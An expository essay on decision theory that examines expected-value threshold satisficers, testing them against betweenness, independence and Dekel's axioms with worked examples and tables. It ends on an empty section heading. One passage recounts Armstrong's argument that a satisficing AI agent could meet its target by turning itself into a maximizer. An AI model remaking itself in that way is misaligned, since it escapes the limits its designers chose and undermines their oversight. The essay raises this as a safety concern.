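# Betweenness, Independence and Dynamic Consistency in Expected-Value Threshold Satisficers

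## What is an expected-value threshold satisficer?

In decision theory, an expected-value threshold satisficer is an agent that considers a gamble good enough if its expected value reaches a fixed threshold. It prefers any gamble that is good enough to any that is not, and is indifferent between gambles within each class. Unlike the agent the theory usually studies, it does not always want the highest expected value available. It also violates the independence axiom, on which the standard theory rests, but satisfies a version of a weaker axiom, betweenness. Since the 1980s, economists have proved theorems about preferences that satisfy betweenness, including theorems about when an agent with such preferences sticks to its plans.

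### Lotteries and preferences

A *lottery* is a probability distribution over finitely many outcomes. A coin flip that yields 0 on heads and 30 on tails is a lottery, and so is a guaranteed 10. These numbers are utilities, which measure how much the agent values an outcome, not sums of money. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, recounts why theorists moved from money to utility. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. The average winnings are infinite, yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility of the winnings instead, with each further dollar adding less utility than the one before. An agent's utilities therefore already reflect its caution about money.

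The *expected value* of a lottery p, written E(p), is the probability-weighted average of its utilities. For the coin flip it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 30 = 15.

A *mixture* of two lotteries p and q gives p with probability a and q with probability 1 − a. Its expected value is the average of the expected values of p and q, with weights a and 1 − a. For example, if p is the coin flip, q is the sure 10 and a = 0.4, the mixture yields 0 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.6 and 30 with probability 0.2. Its expected value is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12.

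An agent *weakly prefers* p to q if it regards p as at least as good as q. It *strictly prefers* p to q if it weakly prefers p to q but not q to p, and it is *indifferent* between them if it weakly prefers each to the other. An expected-value maximizer strictly prefers the coin flip, which has an expected value of 15, to the sure 10. It is indifferent between the sure 10 and a one-in-three chance of 30 with 0 otherwise, since both have an expected value of 10.

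One lottery *stochastically dominates* another if shifting probability from worse outcomes to better ones turns the second into the first. An even chance of 10 or 30 dominates 10 for sure, because half of the probability moves from 10 to 30.

### One line through the triangle

For a fixed threshold t, a lottery is *satisfactory* if its expected value is at least t and *unsatisfactory* if it is below t. The threshold satisficer weakly prefers p to q exactly when p is satisfactory or q is unsatisfactory. If satisfactory lotteries score 1 and unsatisfactory ones score 0, this is the same as weakly preferring p to q exactly when p's score is at least as high as q's. The ranking is therefore complete and transitive, because the usual ordering of numbers is.

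Machina plots lotteries over three fixed outcomes as points in a triangle, with the probability x of the worst outcome on the horizontal axis and the probability y of the best outcome on the vertical axis. The middle outcome has the remaining probability. If the outcomes have utilities 0, 10 and 30, the bottom left corner represents a certain 10, the bottom right corner a certain 0 and the top corner a certain 30. The expected value at a point is 10 − 10x + 20y, which is at least 10 exactly when y is at least half of x. With a threshold of t = 10, the satisfactory lotteries are therefore those on or above the straight line from the bottom left corner to the point on the sloping edge that gives a two-thirds chance of 0 and a one-third chance of 30.

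In the same triangle, the indifference curves of an expected-value maximizer are parallel lines of slope ½, one for each level of expected value, and the maximizer prefers higher lines to lower ones. For the satisficer, only the line at the threshold matters. That line is not a full indifference curve, because the satisficer is equally content with every lottery above it.

The slope of that line shows that the best outcome lies twice as far above the threshold as the worst lies below it (20 against 10). Once a zero point and a unit are chosen, this ratio determines all three utilities. But the agent does not use the utilities away from the boundary. For example, it is indifferent between 10 for sure and an even chance of 10 or 30, although the second lottery stochastically dominates the first. It therefore violates *monotonicity*, the requirement that an agent strictly prefer a dominating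 lottery. It never prefers the dominated lottery, however, because shifting probability towards better outcomes cannot lower an expected value.

### Independence and betweenness

The *independence* axiom requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leave their ranking unchanged. For example, an agent that prefers p to q must also prefer an even chance of p or r to an even chance of q or r. Machina gives the usual defence. Suppose you must choose between p and q before a coin is flipped. On heads you get the one you chose, and on tails you get r regardless. Your choice matters only if the coin lands heads, so you should choose as you would without the coin.

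Many people do not answer that way. The best-known evidence is a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version with an urn of 80 red balls, 19 green and one blue. In the first choice, option A pays £1000 on green or blue, option B pays £1200 on green, and both pay nothing otherwise. The second choice is between C and D, which are the same bets except that a red ball pays £1000, so C pays £1000 for sure. Many people choose B over A and C over D.

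The independence axiom rules out this combination of choices. Without the red balls, both choices are between £1000 for sure and a 95 per cent chance of £1200. The red balls add an 80 per cent chance of nothing to both options in the first choice, and an 80 per cent chance of £1000 to both options in the second. Under the axiom, this common part should not affect the choice. Defenders of expected utility replied that people would correct themselves once they saw the coin-flip argument. Machina cites three experiments in which subjects read arguments for both sides, and none found a predominant shift towards the choices that expected utility permits.

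Against this background, Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, replaced independence with *betweenness*. Informally, betweenness says that if an agent is indifferent between two lotteries, any mixture of the two is equally good. (Dekel's formal axiom also has a clause on strict preference, which matters a great deal for the satisficer.) Betweenness follows from independence. If p and q are equally good, independence implies that they remain equally good when each is mixed with q in the same proportion. The first becomes a mixture of p and q, and the second is still q, so the mixture is as good as q. *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity* (2024) includes this result as a lemma, stated as the convexity of indifference sets. Betweenness does not imply independence, however. In the triangle, Dekel's axiom keeps the indifference curves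 straight but lets their slopes differ, so the curves can fan out, which is how Machina explains the Allais choices.

Betweenness was attractive for theoretical reasons as well as for fitting the Allais data. Dekel notes that betweenness preferences are both quasi-concave (a mixture is never worse than its worst component) and quasi-convex (a mixture is never better than its best component). Quasi-concavity is necessary for the standard proof that games have a Nash equilibrium. Quasi-convexity is necessary and sufficient for dynamic consistency, according to a result Dekel takes from Green. These theoretical reasons probably matter more than the fit to data, since *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) reports evidence against betweenness too.

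The threshold satisficer fits the informal statement of betweenness. Its boundary is straight, so any mixture of two lotteries on the same side stays on that side. But it can violate independence, because the common part of a mixture contributes to the expected value and can determine whether the mixture reaches the threshold t.

### Simon's satisficer and the forum's

The word *satisficing* comes from Herbert Simon, who doubted that people can carry out the calculations that expected utility theory requires. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he suggested replacing the full scale of pay-offs with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. One objection is that the seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may never face both offers at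 once, since offers can arrive one at a time and he must accept or reject each before he hears the next. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) likewise described satisficing as ending the search at the first alternative that meets one's level of aspiration.

That is a rule for searching, which is different from a threshold on expected value. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, identify two elements in Simon's model, an aspiration level and search. The threshold satisficer has an aspiration level but does not search. It ranks all lotteries at once, regardless of the order in which it meets them. The house seller may well prefer $25,000, but he stops before anyone offers it. Stopping early can even be a way of maximizing. In an appendix, Simon works out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the distribution of future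 offers, and it equals the expected sale price if he holds out for another day. The threshold satisficer, by contrast, is indifferent between two satisfactory lotteries even when both are available.

An expected-value threshold satisficer knows every probability and computes every average exactly, so limited computing ability can't justify its satisficing. Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the probabilities are known, and is useful when the possible outcomes themselves are unknown.

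Simon's own rule for risky options was also stricter than a threshold on the average, because it required every possible outcome to be satisfactory. His 1955 paper comes closest to the agent defined above in a remark on linear programming, where he notes that a planner who requires the pay-off only to exceed a given amount, instead of maximizing it, adds one more linear inequality to the constraints. The condition E(p) ≥ t is likewise a linear inequality in the probabilities.

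The threshold on expected value appears explicitly in discussions of artificial agents. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong (2011) considered machines that stop seeking more once they have enough. His example is an agent that values paperclips and has an expected-value target of 9, which it meets once it is 90 per cent sure of having built ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. Armstrong did not think the design was safe, because such an agent can often reach its target easily by turning itself into a maximizer. Several commenters objected that he had left the agent underspecified. One pointed out that it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, and proposed capping the value of each outcome instead of the average.

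With the cap or threshold at 10, four lotteries are enough to separate the candidates:

| | 10 for sure | Even chance of 0 or 30 | Even chance of 0 or 10 | 10% chance of 30, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Threshold satisficer | satisfactory | satisfactory | unsatisfactory | unsatisfactory |
| Average, then cap | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Cap, then average | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
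| Simon's rule | satisfactory | unsatisfactory | unsatisfactory | unsatisfactory |

An agent that caps each outcome's value before averaging is an expected-utility maximizer with a bounded utility function, so it obeys independence. An agent that averages first and then caps the result agrees with the threshold satisficer above the threshold but still ranks the lotteries below it. A later proposal, *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, studies agents that try to make an expectation *equal* a target. If such an agent treats all misses alike, it fails even the informal version of betweenness. With a target of 10, for example, a sure 0 and a sure 30 both miss, but a lottery that gives 0 with probability two thirds and 30 with probability one third hits the target.

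Another comment on Armstrong's post describes a game show. Sally is a satisficer with a threshold of 9. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns that down, she gets 10. Before the toss, the plan of taking the 9 has an expected value of 8.5 and the plan of holding out has an expected value of 9, so only holding out is satisfactory. Once she has won, a certain 9 is satisfactory too. The commenter assumed that she would take it, as someone who stops at the first good-enough offer would. Her ranking actually leaves her indifferent between 9 and 10, but this is still a problem because it gives her no reason to keep to her original plan.

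Yet Sally's preferences are quasi-convex, meaning that mixing two unsatisfactory lotteries never produces a satisfactory one. Dekel, following Green, links quasi-convexity to dynamic consistency. Either that theorem uses a different definition of consistency, or it relies on an assumption that Sally does not meet. One candidate is a form of monotonicity, which Dekel's main theorems require and the threshold satisficer lacks. This leaves open which theorems about betweenness preferences hold for this agent.

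## In what sense does it satisfy betweenness?

Economists use the word "betweenness" for at least three different axioms. Most agents they study meet standard assumptions about continuity and dominance that make the three equivalent. The threshold satisficer does not meet those assumptions, and it satisfies two versions of betweenness but violates the third.

### Three versions of the axiom

*Indifference betweenness* is the informal version of the axiom given earlier. It concerns only mixtures of equally good lotteries. Gul and Lantto (*Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, 1990) adopt this version for their theorem on decision trees. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (*An Explicit Representation for Disappointment Aversion and Other Betweenness Preferences*, 2020) also adopt it, interpreting it as neutrality toward mixing, which means that the agent neither seeks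 nor avoids such mixtures.

*Weak-preference betweenness* applies to every pair of lotteries. If the agent weakly prefers p to q, it must weakly prefer p to any mixture of the two, and any mixture to q. *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* (Phade and Anantharam, 2020) calls this version "betweenness" and the indifference version "weak betweenness", so the names are easy to confuse.

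*Strict betweenness* requires that if the agent strictly prefers p to q, every proper mixture of them (one that gives both lotteries a positive probability) is strictly worse than p and strictly better than q. Dekel's formal axiom combines strict betweenness with indifference betweenness.

For complete and transitive rankings, weak-preference betweenness implies indifference betweenness. If p and q are equally good, weak-preference betweenness makes any mixture of them no better than p and no worse than q, so the mixture is as good as both. The converse is false. An agent that faces only lotteries yielding 30 with probability x and 0 otherwise might rank values of x from one third to two thirds highest, larger values next and smaller values lowest. Each class is an interval, so mixing two lotteries from one class gives another lottery in that class, and indifference betweenness holds. But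 the agent prefers a coin flip between 0 and 30 to either a sure 30 or a sure 0, which violates weak-preference betweenness.

Strict betweenness is the most demanding of the three. Akita (2024), in *A Simple Proof of the Representation Theorem for Betweenness Preferences*, assumes only the strict version and uses continuity to derive the indifference version. Continuity is unnecessary if the ranking is complete and transitive. Suppose strict betweenness holds and p and q are equally good, but some mixture m of them is better than both. Let r be an even mixture of p and m. By strict betweenness, r is worse than m and better than p, so it is also better than q. But m lies on the line from r to q, so strict betweenness also makes m worse than r, which is a contradiction. The same argument with the rankings reversed rules out a mixture that is worse than both.

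### Mixtures on the same side and across the threshold

The satisficer meets the indifference version of betweenness. A mixture's expected value lies between those of its components, so a mixture of two lotteries from the same class is also in that class.

Weak-preference betweenness adds only the case where p is satisfactory and q is not. It holds there trivially, because the satisficer ranks no lottery above a satisfactory one and no lottery below an unsatisfactory one.

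It follows that the satisficer's preferences are both quasi-concave and quasi-convex, since it never ranks a mixture below both components or above both.

Other agents do make such judgements. Phade and Anantharam give examples from cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people give small chances more weight than their probability warrants. Alice prefers a 34 per cent chance of $20,000 to a 17 per cent chance of $30,000. But she likes a mixture that selects the $30,000 gamble with probability 1/17, and the $20,000 gamble otherwise, even more, because she overweights the resulting 1 per cent chance of $30,000. Her preferences are not quasi-convex, and she has a problem with commitment because she will want to switch gambles if the draw selects the $30,000 one. Charlie, in their second example, values each of two gambles at 2.000 but an even mixture of them at only 1.985, so his preferences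 are not quasi-concave.

Experiments suggest that many people resemble Alice or Charlie more than the satisficer. Colin Camerer and Teck Hua Ho's *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* reports widespread violations that intransitive preferences do not explain. The violations were less systematic when subjects saw the mixture as a gamble over gambles instead of a single list of final probabilities. Burghart, Epper and Fehr's *The Two Faces of Independence* (2014) found violations indirectly. It proves that, for continuous and monotone preferences, independence is equivalent to betweenness plus *homotheticity*, the requirement that two equally good lotteries remain equally good when each is mixed with the worst outcome. About a third of the participants satisfied homotheticity but violated independence, so they must have violated betweenness.

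### Why strict betweenness fails

Suppose the satisficer strictly prefers p to q. Then p is satisfactory and q is not. A proper mixture of the two is either satisfactory, and so as good as p, or unsatisfactory, and so as bad as q. Strict betweenness requires it to be worse than p and better than q, so the axiom fails for every strictly ranked pair and every proper mixture of that pair.

Where the mixture changes class depends on the expected values. It is satisfactory exactly when the probability a of getting p is at least

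a* = (t − E(q)) / (E(p) − E(q)).

With t = 10, let p be an even chance of 0 or 30 and q a sure 0. Since E(p) = 15 and E(q) = 0, a* is two thirds. A mixture with a 70 per cent chance of p is as good as p, and one with a 60 per cent chance of p is as bad as q. If p were a sure 10, which just reaches the threshold, a* would be 1 and any chance of q would make the mixture unsatisfactory.

The satisficer's indifference sets are *thick*, meaning that in the triangle of lotteries over 0, 10 and 30, each set fills an area instead of a line. Strict betweenness does not allow this. If a lottery p is in the interior of a thick set, the set also contains every lottery sufficiently close to p. If the agent strictly prefers another lottery r to p, then mixing a small enough chance of r into p gives a lottery that is still in the set and therefore as good as p. But strict betweenness requires this mixture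 to be better than p.

Some authors state only the indifference version because it implies the strict version if preferences are continuous and the agent strictly prefers dominating lotteries, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove. Suppose such an agent prefers p to q, yet finds some proper mixture of them as good as p. If p is the best outcome for certain, p dominates the mixture, so the agent must strictly prefer p, which contradicts the assumption. For other lotteries p, the proof uses continuity to construct two equally good lotteries, one of which dominates the other. The satisficer violates monotonicity and can be indifferent between such lotteries, so no contradiction arises.

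Gul and Lantto take the same step in the proof of their theorem. They define betweenness by indifference alone, then use monotonicity and a result of Dekel's to obtain strict betweenness. A theorem can therefore rely on strict betweenness even if its statement mentions only the indifference version.

### Dekel's axioms one by one

Dekel's main theorem for lotteries with finitely many outcomes uses four axioms. To check whether the satisficer meets them, let the outcomes again have utilities 0, 10 and 30, with a threshold of 10.

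The *ordering* axiom requires a complete and transitive ranking with a best and a worst lottery, both of which are sure outcomes. The satisficer's ranking meets this requirement, with a sure 10 and a sure 30 tied for best, which Dekel allows, and a sure 0 among the worst.

*Solvability* requires that if the agent strictly prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is as good as q. The satisficer has only two classes of lotteries, so it never strictly ranks three, and the axiom holds vacuously. Gul and Lantto's continuity condition also holds vacuously, because it starts from three strictly ranked lotteries.

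Dekel's second theorem, which covers all probability distributions, replaces solvability with a stronger form of *continuity*. For any lottery p, the set of lotteries at least as good as p and the set of lotteries no better than p must both be closed, meaning that each contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The satisficer fails this condition at the threshold, which is 10 in this example. Lotteries that yield 30 with probability 0.33, 0.333, 0.3333 and so on, and 0 otherwise, have expected values of 9.9, 9.99, 9.999 and so on, so all are unsatisfactory and no better than a sure 0. But in the limit the probability is one third and the expected value is 10, which is satisfactory and therefore better than a sure 0.

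Redefining "satisfactory" as strictly above the threshold would not help, because the satisfactory set would then not be closed. No agent with exactly two classes can satisfy this condition. On the line between a lottery from one class and a lottery from the other, the class must change at some point. That point belongs to one class but is also a limit of lotteries from the other.

Dekel's *monotonicity* axiom is weaker than the requirement that an agent strictly prefer dominating lotteries. It starts from the agent's own ranking of sure outcomes, so indifference between a sure 10 and a sure 30 does not violate it. What it requires is that this ranking survive when the agent mixes both outcomes, in the same proportion, with the best or the worst outcome. This makes it a restricted form of independence. The satisficer can violate it in two ways:

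- It strictly prefers a sure 10 to a sure 0. Mixing each half and half with a sure 0 gives expected values of 5 and 0, both unsatisfactory, so the strict preference disappears.
- It is indifferent between a sure 10 and a sure 30. Mixing each half and half with a sure 0 gives expected values of 5 and 15, so the indifference turns into a strict preference for the second mixture.

The remaining axiom is *betweenness* itself, of which the satisficer meets the indifference half and fails the strict half.

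### The representation theorem

An expected-utility maximizer uses the same utilities to evaluate every lottery. Dekel's theorem describes an agent whose utilities can depend on how good the lottery is. Let u(w, v) be the utility of outcome w at level v, scaled so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1 at every level. The value of a lottery p is the number v that solves

Σ p(w) u(w, v) = v,

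where p(w) is the probability of outcome w. The representation is *implicit* because v appears on both sides. Dekel proves that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if they have a representation of this kind, in which each lottery has exactly one value and the agent prefers higher values.

For any fixed v, the equation is linear in the probabilities, so the lotteries with that value lie on a straight line in the triangle. The utilities and the slope of the line may differ between values of v. To find the utilities for each value, Dekel takes its indifference line, draws lines parallel to it as though the agent were an expected-utility maximizer, and reads off the utilities that would produce them.

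Faruk Gul's model of disappointment aversion, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues discuss, illustrates betweenness. Its agent values a lottery by a weighted average of utilities, with extra weight on outcomes no better than the lottery's own value. Suppose those outcomes count double. An even chance of 0 or 30 then has a value of (2 × 0 + 30) / 3 = 10, the same as a sure 10. Mixing the two evenly gives 0 with probability ¼, 10 with probability ½ and 30 with probability ¼. Since 0 and 10 count double, the weights are in the ratio 2 : 4 : 1 and the mixture's value is (0 + 40 + 30) / 7 = 10, as betweenness requires.

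If x is the probability of 0 and y the probability of 30, three of this agent's indifference lines are:

| Value of the lottery | Outcomes that count double | Indifference line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | y = ¾x − ¼ |
| 10 | 0 and 10 | y = x |
| 20 | 0 and 10 | y = ⅔x + ⅔ |

The lines are straight but, unlike an expected-value maximizer's, they are not parallel.

The threshold satisficer has no such representation. In Dekel's representation, a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability v and the worst otherwise has value v, so raising the probability of the best outcome always makes the lottery strictly better. For the satisficer, raising that probability improves the lottery at only one point. If the outcomes are 30 and 0 and the threshold is 10, that point is a probability of one third, and the satisficer is indifferent to any further increase.

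Dropping monotonicity does not remove this obstacle. Dekel proves a version of the theorem without that axiom in an appendix, but he keeps strict betweenness, and the same continuum of levels follows. Payró's *Mixture-betweenness* (2025) extends the representation from lotteries to any compact convex set of options. This lets him apply it to menus from which a person will choose later, and to investments whose returns depend on uncertain events, where the investor's beliefs about those events shift as the stakes rise. His theorem does not require monotonicity either, but it assumes closed-set continuity and both halves of Dekel's betweenness axiom. It does not cover the satisficer, who violates both the continuity assumption and the axiom.

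One part of the geometry does carry over. For each level, Akita's proof uses a flat surface to separate the lotteries that are at least as good as that level from those that are worse, then derives the utilities at that level from the surface. The satisficer has one such surface, the set of lotteries with an expected value of exactly t. Whether convex classes alone guarantee such a boundary is a separate question.

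### A coarser version of the maximizer's ranking

Whenever the satisficer strictly prefers p to q, p has the higher expected value, because a strict preference means that E(p) ≥ t and E(q) < t. An expected-value maximizer with the same utilities would therefore also strictly prefer p.

The converse does not hold, since the maximizer also has strict preferences between lotteries in the same class. The satisficer's ranking is therefore coarser than the maximizer's. The satisficer is indifferent between many lotteries that the maximizer distinguishes, but it never reverses the maximizer's order.

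A lottery with the highest expected value on a menu is always among the satisficer's best options, because it is satisfactory if anything on the menu is, and if nothing is, all the options are tied. The satisficer may still choose something else, such as a sure 10 when a sure 30 is available. If it broke every tie in favour of the higher expected value, it would rank lotteries exactly as the maximizer does and would satisfy all of Dekel's axioms.

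For the same reason, changing the threshold can create a strict preference or turn one into indifference, but it cannot reverse one. Suppose two satisficers have the same utilities but thresholds of 10 and 20. Between a sure 10 and a sure 0, the first strictly prefers the 10 and the second is indifferent. Between a sure 30 and a sure 10, the first is indifferent and the second strictly prefers the 30. They can never have opposite strict preferences, because any strict preference is for the lottery with the higher expected value.

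## How does it violate independence?

The satisficer violates independence because a component shared by two mixtures changes how much the rest of each has to contribute.

### The shifted threshold

Take a mixture that gives p with probability a and r otherwise. Its expected value is aE(p) + (1 − a)E(r), so it reaches t exactly when

E(p) ≥ s, where s = (t − (1 − a)E(r)) / a.

The number s is the *shifted threshold*, the expected value p must reach for the whole lottery to reach t, given what r yields. Rearranging the formula shows how far the threshold moves:

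s = t + ((1 − a)/a) × (t − E(r)).

The threshold s is higher than t when r is below t, because p must be above t to compensate, and lower than t when r is above t. The factor (1 − a)/a is the odds of getting r instead of p. At even odds, s differs from t by as much as r does. If p has a one-in-ten chance, s differs from t by nine times as much.

If we replace p with another lottery q and keep r and a the same, the shifted threshold s also stays the same. The agent therefore ranks the two mixtures as a satisficer with threshold s would rank p and q. Independence requires this ranking to match the ranking at threshold t. It fails when exactly one of the two lotteries has an expected value between t and s (including the lower end but not the upper), because only that lottery changes class. If both expected values are in this range, both lotteries change class and remain equally good.

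### A lost preference and a broken indifference

Suppose the threshold is 10. The satisficer strictly prefers a sure 12 to a sure 8. Mixing each with a sure 30 at even odds gives expected values of 21 and 19, which are both satisfactory, so the preference disappears. The shifted threshold is −10, and both 12 and 8 exceed it.

The satisficer is also indifferent between a sure 12 and a sure 30. Mixing each equally with a sure 0 gives expected values of 6 and 15. Only the second mixture is satisfactory, so the satisficer strictly prefers it. The shifted threshold here is 20, which is above 12 but below 30.

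Both generous and poor common components can either create or remove preferences. Mixing 12 and 8 evenly with 0 gives expected values of 6 and 4, which are both unsatisfactory, so the strict preference for 12 over 8 disappears. A 20 per cent chance of 30 lowers the threshold for the other component to 5. This creates a preference for 8 over 2, because the mixtures have expected values of 12.4 and 7.6 and only the first is satisfactory.

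The agent never reverses a strict preference, which would mean strictly preferring p to q but strictly preferring the mixture containing q to the mixture containing p. For a reversal, the two lotteries would have to change class in opposite directions, and a shift in the threshold moves lotteries in only one direction. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book that defends the axioms of expected utility theory, treats the three kinds of violation separately. Its weakest version of independence rules out only reversals, so the satisficer meets it. A stronger version also rules out the loss of a strict preference, and the strongest rules out broken indifferences too.

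The book notes that the weakest version of independence cannot replace the stronger ones in the standard axioms for expected utility. The satisficer shows why, since it meets the other axioms (continuity only vacuously) and never reverses a preference, yet does not maximize expected utility. The book also argues that agents who lose strict preferences can be exploited, but that argument needs a further assumption about dominance, which the satisficer does not meet.

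John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom in their founding work on expected utility. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, explain that the axiom was implicit in their notation, which mixed whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of individual lotteries. Mixing classes makes sense only if replacing a lottery with an equally good one never changes the class of the mixture. The satisficer has two classes, "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory", and the class of an even mixture of the two depends on which lotteries are mixed. For example, 12 and 30 are both satisfactory, but an even mixture of 12 and 0 is unsatisfactory while an even mixture of 30 and 0 is satisfactory.

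Fishburn and Wakker also describe how Paul Samuelson, in correspondence in 1950, persuaded Leonard Savage that expected utility requires independence in full. Savage and Milton Friedman had claimed that quasi-concavity and quasi-convexity were enough. The satisficer would have been a counterexample to that claim, since it has both properties and violates independence.

### When mixing changes nothing

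If E(r) = t, the second formula gives s = t, whatever a is. Mixing with such an r never moves a lottery across the threshold, so it preserves every ranking. With t = 10, mixing 12 and 8 evenly with a sure 10 gives 11 and 9, and the strict preference remains. Mixing 12 and 30 evenly with the sure 10 gives 11 and 20, and the indifference remains.

Both kinds of violation occur for any threshold t strictly between the lowest and highest utilities. Mixing in a small enough chance of the worst outcome raises the threshold that the original lotteries must meet, but not beyond the highest utility. This leaves some lotteries below t, some in the gap between t and the raised threshold, and some above the gap. After mixing, the agent no longer strictly prefers a lottery in the gap to one below t, and is no longer indifferent between a lottery in the gap and one above it.

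The case where *t* equals the highest utility is different. Suppose both are 30. Only a lottery that yields 30 for certain is satisfactory, so mixing in any chance of something worse makes it unsatisfactory. Strict preferences can still disappear. The agent prefers a sure 30 to a sure 12, but is indifferent between the lotteries it gets by mixing each evenly with 0.

Mixing, however, always preserves indifference. Two satisfactory lotteries both have an expected value of 30, so mixing each with the same r gives two lotteries with the same expected value. Two unsatisfactory lotteries remain unsatisfactory after mixing, because no r has a surplus to offset their shortfall.

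Fishburn and Wakker list three versions of the independence axiom, one each for indifference, weak preference and strict preference, and note that they are equivalent under suitable conditions on ordering and continuity. An agent with its threshold at the highest utility satisfies the first two and violates the third. It can do so because it fails the continuity condition, in the closed-set form that no agent with exactly two classes can meet. The first published statements of independence, by Jacob Marschak and John Nash in 1950, both used the version for indifference, so this agent satisfies independence as they stated it.

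If the threshold is higher still, or no higher than the lowest utility, all lotteries are in one class. The agent is then indifferent between them all, so it trivially satisfies independence.

### A different pattern from Allais

The agents that Dekel's theory was built for violate independence in another way. Burghart and colleagues illustrate this with two choices from experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with a 75 per cent chance of nothing mixed into each option, so independence requires the same ranking in both.

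Give $0, $3,000 and $4,000 the utilities 0, 10 and 13. The disappointment-averse agent described earlier, which counts outcomes no better than the lottery's own value double, makes the same choices as most people in the experiment. No threshold satisficer has those strict preferences:

| | 80% chance of 13 | 10 for sure | 20% chance of 13 | 25% chance of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10.4 | 10 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
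| Disappointment-averse value | 8.67 | 10 | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| Satisficer, t = 10.2 | satisfactory | unsatisfactory | unsatisfactory | unsatisfactory |
| Satisficer, t = 10 | satisfactory | satisfactory | unsatisfactory | unsatisfactory |
| Satisficer, t = 2.55 | satisfactory | satisfactory | satisfactory | unsatisfactory |

In each pair, the chance of 13 has the higher expected value, so any strict preference the satisficer has must favour it. With a threshold of 10.2, it has a strict preference only in the first pair. With a threshold of 2.55, it has one only in the second, and with a threshold of 10, it has none in either. At 10 it might still *choose* as most people did, taking the sure 10 in the first pair and the 20 per cent chance of 13 in the second, but only because it is indifferent within each pair. An observer who saw only these choices could mistake it for an agent with Allais preferences.

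In the triangle of lotteries, mixing p and q with r moves both points towards r, so the segment joining them becomes shorter but keeps its direction. An expected-value maximizer's indifference lines are parallel, so the segment meets them at the same angle in any position, and the ranking stays the same. A disappointment-averse agent's indifference lines may be steeper or flatter in the new position, which can reverse the ranking.

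The satisficer's preferences depend on a single fixed line, made up of the lotteries whose expected value equals the threshold. If the line separates p from q, the agent strictly prefers one to the other. Mixing both with a third lottery moves the segment between them. A strict preference disappears if the whole segment moves to one side of the line, and one appears if a segment that was on one side moves across it. The satisficer has no other parallel lines to rank the two ends of a segment when both are on the same side.

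### Should a common component matter?

Savage illustrated the intuition behind independence with an example that Fishburn and Wakker retell. A businessman would buy a property if the Republican candidate were going to win the next election, and also if the Democrat were. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. The satisficer can agree, because if buying is satisfactory and not buying is unsatisfactory under either winner, the same is true before the election, whatever the odds.

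The violation arises when the purchase makes no difference under one election result. Suppose that under a Republican, buying yields 12 and not buying yields 8, and that under a Democrat the businessman gets 30 either way. Buying can only help. But if the odds are even, buying has an expected value of 21 and not buying has one of 19. Both exceed the satisficing businessman's threshold of 10, so he doesn't care whether he buys.

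The usual argument against his indifference is that the two results are mutually exclusive. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one because the two can be worn together, but the man can't combine the 30 and the 12 because he gets only one of them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had used the phrase "mutually exclusive" to rule out such complementarity, and Samuelson wrote that brooding over it had convinced him of the axiom.

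One can defend the satisficer by saying that it does not treat the outcomes as complementary. An outcome worth 12 counts as 12 whatever else might have happened, and the common component changes only how much the rest must contribute for the whole to be good enough. This defence leaves the utilities unchanged, whereas a common defence of Allais preferences changes them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that winning nothing after near-certain success may bring frustration, which belongs in the description of the outcome.

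The reply is reasonable if the requirement applies to an average. Suppose the agent faces the same even gamble between 8 and 30 a thousand times. The textbook gives a probability of 0.999 that a fair coin lands tails in 45 to 55 per cent of a thousand tosses, in which case the agent's average would be between 17.9 and 20.1, well above 10, because the good rounds make up for the bad ones. But if the agent gets 8 in a single gamble, the 30 it might have won does not make up for it, and the agent could have had 12 instead.

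Even the repeated case supports averaging more than it supports a threshold. Over a thousand rounds, replacing each 8 with a 12 would add about 2,000 to the total, and the satisficer has to regard that gain as worthless. An agent can limit what it wants without violating independence. The agent described earlier does this by capping each outcome's value at 10 before averaging. It treats 12 and 30 alike, both on their own and when mixed with 0, and it still prefers 12 to 8 when each is mixed with 30. A defender of the satisficer therefore can't justify the violation just by saying that the agent already has enough. The defender needs a reason to apply the limit to the average instead of to the outcomes, and it is hard to see what that reason would be for a gamble that happens only once.

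Surveys of what people endorse do not settle the matter. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) tested four axioms, including branch independence, a condition related to independence which says that a branch common to both options should not affect the choice. About a quarter of participants made lottery choices that clearly violated an axiom, and nearly 70 per cent of these violations were intentional, which counts against dismissing all violations as slips. But the figures pool axioms as different as transitivity and stochastic dominance, and people can violate an axiom on purpose for reasons unrelated to a threshold.

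## What do two convex indifference classes guarantee?

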